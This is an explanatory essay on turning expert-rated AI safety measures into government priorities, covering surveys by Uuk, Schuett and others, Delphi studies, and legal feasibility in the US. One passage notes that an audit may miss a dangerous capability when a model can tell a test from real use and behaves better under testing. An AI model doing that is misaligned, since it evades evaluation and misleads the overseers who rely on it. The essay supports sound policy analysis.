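# From expert-rated AI safety measures to government priorities: feasibility, side effects and the gap between voluntary practice and mandates

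## What does it take to turn an expert rating into a government priority?

An AI safety measure is a practice meant to reduce risk from artificial intelligence. Researchers have surveyed specialists on which measures would work, and legislators have begun to write a few into law. An expert rating is one surveyed specialist's judgement of a measure, usually how strongly they agree that it would reduce a risk. A government priority is a measure to which a state devotes legal authority, staff and political effort ahead of other things it could do. A high rating is a good reason to look closely at a measure, but it is not enough to decide whether a government should require it, because survey respondents answer a narrower question than the one a minister or legislator faces.

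Most of the measures concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and particularly the companies that train the most capable ones, known as frontier developers.

### Measures and the people who carry them out

Three examples are third-party audits, incident reports and "know your customer" checks. In a third-party audit, an independent body can examine a new model or the company's safety practices before the company releases the model. In an incident report, a developer can document something that went wrong and share the account with an authority or other companies. In a "know your customer" check, a term taken from banking, a company can check who its customers are before giving them access to a powerful system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, describes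 all three as already in some use.

The full range of mitigations is much wider. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project centred at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". It sorts 831 mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories. The mitigations were taken from 13 documents dated 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and a Californian bill.

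| Category in the MIT taxonomy | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Board risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protection of model weights against theft, filters on inputs and outputs |
| Operational process | 295 | Third-party audits, identity checks, release in stages |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reports, published test results |
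| No category | 16 | "Avoiding hype", company risk culture |

Audits belong to the largest subcategory, testing and auditing, which has 127 measures from 12 of the 13 documents. Incident reporting has 30 measures, and access management, which includes identity checks, has 23. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a measure appears may not reflect its importance or how widely it is adopted, and their taxonomy does not cover effectiveness, cost or how measures interact. Many of the 831 entries do not specify which risk they address. An earlier draft, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), notes that the term "risk management" is so loose that an organisation could do almost anything about risk and claim to be practising it, which is a problem for anyone drafting a rule.

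Developers carry out most of these measures and hold most of the relevant information, such as what data went into a model, what problems arose in training and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this never leaves the company, though auditors can uncover some of it if they have access. Regulators can do some testing of their own, as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart do before some releases. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues against making governments the main auditors, because the systems change fast and the work takes deep specialisation and often long access to confidential material. On that view, the state should set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, supervise them, and punish negligent audits. Regulators get the power to do any of this from legislatures. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives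 on 23 July 2026 and cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), includes independent evaluation and reporting in its full title.

### From habit to legal duty

The same measure can have different legal statuses, as incident reporting shows. A developer may write up its failures and share the lessons with other firms without announcing that it does so, and it can stop without anyone outside noticing.

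A public promise to report incidents is a commitment by the company. Outsiders can compare its conduct with its words, and a breach may damage its reputation somewhat. But the company wrote the promise and can change it. Anthropic, a frontier developer, did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, since updated), Anthropic cited collective action problems, in which a firm that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on.

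Under an industry standard, a standards body or a group of firms, rather than a single company, defines what counts as an incident and what a report must contain. Each firm can still ignore the standard unless a customer insists on it or a government makes it a condition of selling to the state.

All of these are voluntary practice: measures that a company adopts without a legal duty, whether or not it has promised them. A mandate is a duty that the law sets and backs with a penalty or another legal consequence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately from content, because voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty, while a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules. Some voluntary instruments also support mandates. Signing the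 European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, for instance, but the code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them.

The most elaborate public commitment is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. A typical framework names a few severe risks, most often chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do research autonomously. It then sets capability thresholds and a response to each. Bengio and colleagues call these "if-then commitments". For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help a novice build one of these weapons, then the developer tightens security and restricts access.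 In the version of OpenAI's framework that they describe, a "High" rating requires safeguards and security controls, and a "Critical" rating requires a halt to further development until specified protections are in place. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, these frameworks rarely include explicit numerical limits on risk, and as of early 2026 there was no standardised external audit of whether companies followed them.

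### The chain from rating to priority

Anyone who argues from a high rating to a government priority has to establish six things:

1. Experts think that the measure reduces the risk.
2. The measure can be done.
3. A government can require it and check it.
4. The requirement changes what companies do.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the harm.
6. The measure deserves scarce attention before other measures.

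Surveys mainly cover the start of this chain, some of them by design. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts and told them to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. This is a sensible way to find out what a measure could achieve at its best, but it means the respondents took as given much of what a government would have to bring about. They could call a measure "not feasible" only if they thought scientific or technical understanding was insufficient.

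A measure is technically feasible if scientific and technical knowledge is mature enough to carry it out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that the tools for implementing policy proposals are often lacking. For example, an audit may miss a dangerous capability if the model can distinguish a test from real use and behaves better in the test.

A measure is institutionally feasible if a government has the legal authority, staff, information and political support to require it and check compliance. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the technical and institutional feasibility of four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. According to its opening summary, computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal, while lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible.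 Institutional feasibility also varies by country. A government with its own large computing facilities can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on foreign cloud providers has less room to do so.

Expert ratings reveal less about political support than about any other part of institutional feasibility. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in 2024, asking separately how desirable and how probable certain policies were. The panel considered the policies it most wanted, including greater citizen participation, less probable and less feasible. It also agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the law's technical detail or scope. Few respondents came from industry, so these are largely the views of academics, officials and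 think tanks. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It includes five real measures that experts favoured but that were costly to industry and of little interest to the public, and four of them made little progress. These cases, which were coded to accompany a computer simulation of politics, suggest a pattern but are not enough to establish it.

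Even if a government can require a measure, the requirement may achieve little, because companies already follow the practice or comply only on paper. The measure's value as a government priority therefore depends on additionality, the part of its effect that would not have happened without the government's action. There does seem to be room for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among AI researchers from around the world, notes that some prominent incidents of the past year were of a kind that researchers had predicted and known how to mitigate for years, and that market incentives alone had not been enough to avoid them. A legal duty would not necessarily have led companies to adopt the known mitigations, and Bengio and colleagues list how to encourage or enforce adoption among the open gaps in the evidence. Where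 every frontier developer already follows a practice, a mandate mostly guards against developers later dropping it, which looks worth something after Anthropic's revision.

A measure can also have side effects, which are consequences, good or bad, other than the intended reduction in risk. An identity check that keeps out criminals may also keep out safety researchers. Even a measure with a clear net benefit competes with others for a regulator's staff and a legislature's time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) shows how to keep this competition separate from merit. Its experts scored the importance of each area of work, and a second metric, cost-effectiveness, weighed that importance against the effort required and how much others were already addressing the area. An important problem that many people are working on can therefore rank lower on cost-effectiveness than a less important one that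 nobody is working on.

Licensing illustrates how a measure can pass the early steps and fail later. A developer would need a government permit before releasing a model. Suppose experts agree that this would reduce risk and, more generously, that reliable tests exist for deciding who gets a permit. A government would still need a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the article by Guha and colleagues, estimates that these would take months, if not years, to establish. The brief also warns that licensing could burden less-resourced organisations most, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of wealthy companies. The proposal may therefore fail on institutional feasibility, and even if a government solved that problem, it would still have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms.

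Weak institutional feasibility need not be permanent. A legislature can create an agency, pay for staff and grant powers to demand information, and the weakness may be a reason to take these steps first. Funding and legislation take longer to help when the necessary science is missing.

### Three questions that people run together

Debates about AI policy often merge three questions that can have different answers: whether a measure is good, whether companies should adopt it, and whether a government should require it now. A strong safety culture, for example, is probably good, and companies should probably cultivate it. But Saeri and colleagues could not place it in their taxonomy because it does not easily translate into discrete actions, and an inspector would have the same difficulty identifying actions to check.

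Pausing development when safeguards are inadequate is the reverse case. A single company may have a defensible reason not to commit to a pause if it expects competitors to continue. That reason is a much weaker objection to a rule that binds all companies, and may even be an argument for one. Whether a company should adopt a measure alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a government should require it of everyone.

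Timing also matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench an ineffective measure, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that decides against a mandate can still fund the missing research, set conditions in its own purchasing, publish guidance or test a rule on a small scale. Some of these steps would supply the staff and knowledge that a later mandate needs.

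## What did experts rate, and what do their ratings show?

Governments have to choose among AI safety measures before anyone can show which ones work. Most of the measures are new, companies apply them in different ways, and the worst harms they are meant to prevent have not happened, so researchers cannot test a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons, for example, by comparing the number of attacks before and after it. Uuk and colleagues see a critical need for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Until those data exist, asking specialists is a reasonable way to start. They can compare a proposal with existing practice in aviation or information security, and they often notice flaws that a legislator would miss. How much governments can conclude from their answers depends on who replied and exactly what they were asked. The survey by Uuk and colleagues, for example, told respondents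 to assume ideal enforcement.

### Seventy-six experts and 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues drew their list of measures from company documents, government guidance and academic proposals. Fifteen participants at a workshop in California in June 2024 rated an initial list of 37 measures, which the researchers then refined to 27. For the main survey in August, they approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Seventy-six completed it, a response rate of 25%. Another 29 started but didn't finish, and the researchers excluded their answers.

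The questions covered only the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which the EU's AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk. Prominent examples at the time were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias and discrimination. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". A respondent who answered every question gave 108 ratings. Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would together reduce systemic risk the most, and they could explain their choices in writing. Their comments filled about 120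 pages.

Uuk and colleagues used these answers to recommend eight priority measures. The table adds together "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" for each risk. The last two columns show how many respondents put each measure in their ten and how often it was marked "not feasible".

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In top ten | "Not feasible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
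| Third-party audits of models before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% | 2.3% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% | 1.7% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Risk assessments before release | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% | 1.3% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | 49% | 0.7% |
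| Intolerable risk thresholds set by a third party | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% | 45% | 3.0% |
| External assessment of how a company tests its models | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 45% | 2.7% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% | 2.0% |

Incident reporting drew the widest agreement on three of the four risks. Many respondents compared it with reporting in aviation and wanted it to include near misses, although one warned that reports could pile up faster than anyone could use them. Incident reporting did less well against bias, where the highest-rated measure was deeper model access for vetted outside researchers, at 80%. That measure is missing from the eight because only 39% of respondents put it in their ten, so some evidently thought it would work but didn't consider it a top priority.

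Experts gave some of their lowest ratings to unlearning, which tries to remove particular harmful knowledge from a trained model, and pre-registration, under which a developer tells a state body about a large training run in advance. Only 16% agreed that unlearning would reduce harm to democratic processes. For each of the four risks, fewer than half agreed that pre-registration would reduce it.

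The cutoff between the eight listed measures and the rest is less sharp than the list suggests. Uuk and colleagues describe the eight as measures that more than 40% of respondents put in their top ten, that more than half thought effective against each risk, and that at least 97% considered feasible. On the published charts, releasing powerful models in stages also meets these criteria. 41% of respondents chose it, between 51% and 62% thought it effective, and fewer than 2% of ratings marked it infeasible. It was left off the list, while filters were included at 42%. In a sample of 76, that is a difference of one person, so governments should not read much into a measure ranking eighth rather than ninth.

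### Agreement is not an effect size

Suppose one expert is certain that incident reporting would cut the chance of a serious attack on a power grid by 2%. She may well strongly agree that it reduces the risk. Another thinks that restricting what models can do might halve the chance or might do nothing, so he somewhat agrees. The first answer appears more favourable in the charts, although the second expert expects a much larger benefit on average. The word "effectively" in the question implies more than a trivial reduction, but each respondent had to decide how much more.

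An agreement of 87% for audits against CBRN risks means that 87% of the sample leaned towards thinking audits are effective. It doesn't measure how much risk audits would remove, so a measure with 75% agreement could remove more. Experts can agree widely on a measure because its benefit is obvious and modest, and disagree about another because it is drastic.

A measure's rank can also depend on how the answers are counted. For critical sectors, audits tie for third counting both levels of agreement, but fall to twelfth counting only "strongly agree", behind measures such as capability restrictions, third-party risk thresholds and whistleblower protections. Incident reporting ranks first either way. Neither count is wrong, because "strongly" might express confidence, the size of the expected effect, or a habit of using the ends of scales, and the survey doesn't show which.

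Choosing ten measures brings respondents closer to setting priorities, because every choice excludes another. The results sometimes differ from the individual ratings. Prohibiting high-stakes applications got below 50% agreement on democratic processes and on bias, yet 46% of respondents put it in their ten, a higher share than three of the eight recommended measures received. Uuk and colleagues suggest that it may work better alongside other measures, but they also say that such differences could be due to inconsistent answers in so long a survey. Respondents also had no budget to work within, so a board risk committee took up one of the ten places, the same as a whole system of outside audits.

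Uuk and colleagues warn readers not to take the percentages as endorsements of implementation, since respondents did not have to consider costs or wider effects fully. An expert could agree that a ban on some model capability would reduce the risk of an attack and still oppose the ban for fear that it would harm medical research.

### Rating a measure at its best

The instruction to assume ideal enforcement made the answers comparable. Without it, one respondent might have rated audits by a skilled, independent team while another rated rushed audits by a consultancy the developer had picked.

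But the assumption helps some measures more than others. It does little for a security control that works or fails on technical grounds, but it helps a pre-release risk assessment a great deal because the comments on that measure were mostly about who would do it. Several respondents said the assessment's value depended heavily on the assessor's independence, and some worried that a company would lean towards release when judging its own product. Respondents had similar doubts about audits, citing the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for expert auditors. Those who followed the instruction had to set aside much of this concern before choosing a rating.

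The ratings may mix judgements of measures at their best with judgements of measures as people expected to see them, because some participants apparently could not separate the two. Participants complained that effectiveness depended on significant "ifs", and many said they chose their ten measures because the measures were practical and open to outside scrutiny. Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures.

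Because the ratings assume full compliance and a capable regulator, low ratings may be more useful to a government than high ones. A measure that few experts think would work under those conditions is unlikely to work under ordinary ones, whereas a high rating leaves open what would happen in practice. This is a reason to be wary of relying on unlearning, at least in the form that existed in 2024. It is a weaker argument against pre-registration, which mainly gives a state information that it can use for other purposes. Asking whether a register reduces risk by itself may therefore undervalue it.

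The survey also described each threat rather vaguely. Some participants would have liked concrete scenarios, such as a state using AI to design a new pathogen or a small group retraining a model for malicious purposes. Different scenarios call for different defences. For example, filters may stop an amateur who uses a developer's own service but do nothing about a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. A single rating for CBRN risks averages over such cases, and each respondent chose which ones to consider.

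### What "not feasible" left out

Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each of the 27 measures sufficiently feasible. Respondents most often marked identity checks on customers (9%), unlearning (8%) and sharing safety cases (7%) as infeasible. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Judging by these figures, there seem to be very few obstacles to any of the measures.

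The infeasibility option covered only scientific and technical maturity, not whether an agency could hire the inspectors or a legislature pass the law. The researchers counted everyone who did not tick it as finding the measure feasible, including people who answered "I don't know". For unlearning, between 25% and 30% of respondents gave that answer, depending on the risk. For advanced information security, which nobody marked as infeasible, more than a fifth did so on every risk. These respondents meant that they did not know whether the measure would reduce the risk, which is little evidence that they thought it feasible.

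Experts who ticked the option could not also rate the measure's effectiveness. Someone who thought that audits would help, but that the methods were only half ready, could report only one of these views. Most people in that position would probably choose a point on the agreement scale.

The percentages also seem to be averages over the four risk areas rather than shares of experts. Two measures have a figure of 0.7%, which would be about half a person in a sample of 76. For identity checks, the average is about seven people per risk area. That is 9% of the sample if the same seven had doubts each time, and more if they differed. "At least 91% of experts" is therefore less exact than it sounds, though this matters less than the treatment of "I don't know".

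Identity checks were rated the least feasible measure of all, which is odd because banks have checked their customers for decades and asking for a passport requires no scientific discovery. Perhaps some respondents doubted that an online service could verify millions of users reliably. Others may have called the checks infeasible to register a practical or political objection, because the survey gave them no other way to record one.

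Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, so their comments cannot represent the whole group, but they are less optimistic than the percentages. Although only 6% rated risk assessments before development "not feasible", those who discussed them broadly agreed that the methods were not mature enough yet, because it is hard to predict what a model will do before training it. Commenters thought unlearning was too new and too easy to reverse. They also had reservations about data curation, which means filtering what a model learns from, because it is labour-intensive and can make the model worse in general. They thought audits, one of the recommended measures, were valuable but doubted that auditors could always find biases or slowly developing risks.

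In the published table of measures, sharing safety cases and transparent governance structures have the same description, word for word. Both are described as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions about developing and releasing models. That describes governance, not a safety case, so if respondents saw this wording, the results for safety cases are hard to interpret. Respondents do seem to have distinguished the two, since 7% of ratings marked safety cases as infeasible and none marked transparent governance that way. They may have seen a correct description or simply gone by the name. Until that is clear, a government should not use the 7% as evidence about safety cases.

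### Who answered

Academics made up 41% of the sample, people at non-profit organisations 40%, and people in industry 7.9% (six people). People in industry made up 17% of the specialists the researchers approached. Roughly one in nine of them took part, compared with nearly three in ten from non-profits. Uuk and colleagues note that they may have missed practical views on implementation, including feasibility, and that academics and non-profit staff may be more worried about AI risks than practitioners are.

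Respondents were also geographically concentrated, with 41% living in the United States, 25% in the EU, 22% in the United Kingdom and 12% elsewhere. The researchers found experts through published papers, colleagues' recommendations and their own networks. This is a normal way to find specialists in a small field, but it tends to find people who already know one another's work. Atte Ojanen, who led the European survey described earlier, is among the named respondents. Surveys with similar results may therefore not be independent evidence, although this overlap does not discredit anyone's answers.

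All 76 respondents were asked about all four risks, and their answers counted equally. Only 12 specialised in CBRN risks and AI, and only eight in critical infrastructure. The agreement that incident reporting would help against CBRN risks therefore comes mostly from people who specialise in other fields. Many AI safety researchers know a good deal about biological misuse, so the figure is still worth reporting, but not as the judgement of 76 biosecurity experts.

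AI safety specialists were more likely than other respondents to choose audits, the measure at the top of the list. Of the 29 specialists, 22 (76%) included audits in their ten choices, compared with 27 of the other 47 respondents (57%). A sample with fewer AI safety researchers would probably have favoured audits by a smaller margin.

With 76 respondents, each person changes a result by 1.3 percentage points. In a random sample of that size, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. This sample was not random, so the calculation is only a guide to how much to trust small differences. It supports the claim that experts rated incident reporting well above unlearning, but it is much less certain that they rated risk assessments above audits.

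### From the ratings to a recommendation

The ratings do not establish Uuk and colleagues' conclusion that regulatory frameworks should mandate independent audits and robust reporting mechanisms, though it may be right. Respondents assumed a competent regulator, so their answers cannot show that passing a law would produce one. The researchers also warn that agreement does not necessarily mean support for adoption, a caution that applies to audits and reporting as much as to the other measures.

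Uuk and colleagues base their eight recommendations on what they call expert consensus on feasibility, but this consensus concerns technical feasibility and counts uncertain answers in favour. They also point out that the highest-rated measures overlap with commitments that leading companies had already made. This overlap is decent evidence that the measures can be carried out in some form, but it also raises the question of how much a mandate would change. Uuk and colleagues did not ask respondents to compare a legal duty with a voluntary commitment.

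The survey does support the more modest conclusion that, if a government can set up a capable regulator, these experts would want it to look first at incident reporting, outside scrutiny of models and risk assessment before release. This could help a government with few staff choose where to start on a long list of candidate measures. In their comments, the experts also named the conditions that would make the measures work, such as independent auditors, clear reporting processes and assessors who know the relevant field. A legislator could check for these before drafting.

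The recommendation on whistleblowers shows the difference between the two conclusions. Respondents rated company policies, such as avoiding restrictive non-disparagement agreements and promising not to retaliate, but Uuk and colleagues infer that the law should protect people who report non-compliance. The inference is plausible, since an employee has little reason to trust a promise from the company she is about to accuse. But it rests on that argument about incentives, not on the finding that 54% of respondents included the company policies among the ten measures they chose.

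### The 2023 survey of what laboratories should do

A smaller survey from the previous year covered many of the same practices. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) contacted 92 experts in April and May 2023 and received 51 responses. The survey was about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated their agreement, on a scale from −2 to 2, with 50 statements about what these "AGI labs" should do, such as commission third-party audits or report safety incidents. The median respondent took 11 minutes to complete the survey.

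The experts agreed with nearly every statement. The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, and on average 85% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for audits, risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, safety restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The least popular practice, notifying other laboratories before releasing a powerful model, still had a mean of 0.4. The survey therefore suggests that the field favours caution in general, but it gives governments little help in choosing between precautions.

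The wording of the statements probably helped raise agreement. Schuett and colleagues kept it abstract on purpose and suspect it had this effect. They regard the abstraction as an advantage because broad support for an idea gives others a basis for working out the details. That seems fair for a project meant to identify emerging best practices, but abstract statements are less helpful for drafting law, where disagreements tend to be about the details. One respondent could endorse audits while picturing a few days of testing by invited outsiders, and another while picturing months of access to confidential material. The statements also had no date, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year and others of the period just before AGI.

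Two later reviewers thought highly of the paper but raised much the same problem. One observed that the items measured agreement in principle without making respondents weigh the trade-offs of real governance, and asked whether the sample leaned towards people who already shared the priorities of AGI safety. The other noted that some statements came from the laboratories' own practices, so laboratory staff were partly being asked to approve of what their employers already did, and added that agreement with a practice could mean many different things.

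The results are somewhat consistent with that last worry. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, and their average agreement was 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more, but familiarity with one's own company's habits would produce the same pattern. Lab staff were less supportive than others of a few practices that would bind their employers more tightly. They gave 0.5 to notifying a state body before release, compared with 1.5 from academics, and 1.4 to pausing development when tests find dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 from everyone else. None of these differences on single practices was statistically significant, which is not surprising with groups of 13 to 25 people. They are still worth following up, because a government would want to know whether companies'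 enthusiasm for safety practices extends to practices that involve the government.

Audits, incident reports and risk assessments before release did well in both surveys, although nearly half the respondents in 2023 worked at AGI labs and only about one in thirteen in 2024 came from industry. Their high standing is therefore probably not just a result of how many respondents came from industry. The agreement is not fully independent, because Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the earlier survey. In 2023 no respondent disagreed that laboratories should screen their customers, but in 2024 identity checks were the measure most often called infeasible. These two findings are compatible, because a practice that companies should adopt may also be one that nobody can yet carry out robustly, and the first survey had no way to record infeasibility.

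### Rating the risks instead of the measures

Some newer and larger expert surveys cover topics other than measures, so a newer or larger survey does not necessarily give better evidence on measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025 with 272 experts from around the world. In a Delphi study, the same panel answers in several rounds and can usually revise its answers after seeing how others responded. This panel rated the probability and severity of 24 risks and judged who was vulnerable to each and who was responsible for dealing with it, but it did not rate individual measures.

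The study asked experts for probabilities, which are more exact than ratings on a scale of agreement. Experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, for example more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. They made one estimate for a world that carries on as usual and another for a world with pragmatic mitigations. Without the mitigations, they judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. With them, five risks still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

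A drop from 18 risks to five suggests that the panel expects mitigation to reduce risk considerably, and this is closer to an effect size than anything in the two surveys of measures. But the count does not show how large the reductions were, since a risk that falls from 11% to 9% crosses the threshold just as one that falls from 30% to 9% does. The definition of catastrophe also covers events of very different severity, since an economic loss of 100 billion dollars is a far lower bar than a million deaths. Finally, the estimates are for mitigations as a package, so the totals could look the same whether audits accounted for most of the expected benefit and identity checks for none of it, or the reverse.

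The panel assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. This is a reason for governments to act, because the people most exposed to the risks are not the ones best placed to reduce them. The ratings do not show which measure governments should require, or whether they have the staff to require it.

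The Delphi study also covers risks that the survey of measures left out. Uuk and colleagues asked about weapons, critical sectors, democracy and bias, and they acknowledge that they did not seek out experts on labour markets. Their respondents did not rate whether audits or incident reports would reduce unemployment, environmental harm or the concentration of power, which are three of the five risks that the Delphi panel still placed above 10% after mitigation. The high ratings for audits and reporting therefore do not show that these measures would reduce those three risks. It is quite possible that none of the 27 measures does much about unemployment, in which case a government worried about jobs would need different measures.

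A survey built for government decisions could borrow from both designs. It would describe one concrete version of a measure, name the threat, and ask each expert how much the measure would lower the probability of a defined harm, with a range to show their uncertainty. It could then repeat the question for a regulator with few staff and incomplete information. The difference between the two answers would show how much the measure's expected benefit depends on the regulator, which the existing ratings don't account for. These questions would be slow to answer, and hardly anyone would finish a survey that covered 27 measures and four risks, so the researchers would have to choose a handful of measures, and the eight from 2024 would be a sensible starting set.

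## Why can an effective and technically feasible measure still be unsuitable for government?

Third-party audits did very well in both surveys of measures. Yet when researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, asked another panel about legal and policy options, mandatory audits came out among the least promising. The results may not reflect a disagreement about audits, because the 2024 respondents assumed a law and a capable regulator, while the RAND panel had to consider whether the United States would put these in place.

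A measure can work and rest on mature science but still be a poor choice for a government. The government may have no legal power to require it, no way to see whether companies comply, or nobody to do the work. The measure may not cover the people who cause the risk, or may add little to what companies already do. It may also be repealed by the next government.

### Two panels on what governments could do

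*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy, conducted in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, the experts evaluated 11 categories of measures that might reduce the likelihood of catastrophes such as a major cyberattack, an AI-assisted bioweapon or a loss of human control. They judged desirability and feasibility as well as effectiveness, so an expert could consider a measure effective but doubt that anyone would manage to introduce it.

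The panel considered most of the categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and it grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks did best, while mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors did worst. The experts also thought that comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to concentrate on the promising options that do not need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours for researchers. Safe harbours protect people who meet stated conditions from some legal liability, so an outsider who probes a model for flaws and reports them responsibly would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

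A short secondary summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), reports that the panel had 16 experts and that they rated nearly all the categories desirable. RAND's own account differs on both points and is the better authority. Delphi panels often lose members between rounds, so 16 may be the number who finished, but that is a guess. The disagreement about desirability matters more. If the experts wanted mandatory audits and only doubted that Congress would pass them, a change in politics would revive the idea. If they were also unsure whether the audits were desirable, as RAND's account suggests, a Congress willing to pass them would not be enough.

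The feasibility ratings are best read as a description of American politics in early 2025. The panel answered during the first weeks of a new US administration, which was withdrawing its predecessor's AI policy, and RAND published the results more than a year later, on 25 March 2026.

The European panel of Ojanen and colleagues rated the same statements for both probability and desirability. Of the panellists, 86% considered it desirable to have robust instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% considered it likely. Four in five expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and no panellist considered this desirable. Probability is not quite the same as feasibility, because governments might be able to conclude a treaty and still choose not to. A low probability rating therefore does not show whether the obstacle is inability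 or unwillingness.

The European and American panels seem to contradict each other on self-regulation. RAND's experts considered voluntary standards one of the two best options, while 80% of the European experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The makeup of the European panel may partly explain the difference, since it had two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second. But the panels also faced different legal situations, which can make the same measure realistic in the EU and unrealistic in the United States. The EU had just adopted a binding AI law, so its experts could start from enforcement, whereas the Americans had no comparable federal law to enforce.

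### Legal authority

A government needs legal authority to compel anything. In the United States, the Constitution limits compelled speech and searches, and companies can invoke both limits against mandatory incident reports and audits.

American courts readily accept rules that make a business state plain facts about its product, but they are more suspicious of rules that make it take a position on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. By that standard, a duty to report that an AI agent broke into a server on a certain date looks fairly safe, but a rule requiring a company to publish its opinion on whether its model endangers humanity would be easier to challenge.

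Government audits may count as searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but it is unclear whether frontier AI would count as one. A law that lets inspectors see model weights or internal test results could probably survive a challenge, but its drafters should let companies contest demands before complying, which would slow inspections.

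A measure's suitability also depends on which government has the power to impose it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law. The White House responded in December 2025 with an executive order to combat state-level regulation (Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In March 2026 it urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student's opinion article in The Progressive. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but Congress can. A state could therefore spend years building an audit regime and lose it to a federal law, which is a problem for RAND's suggestion that progress may depend on the states.

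### What an outsider can check

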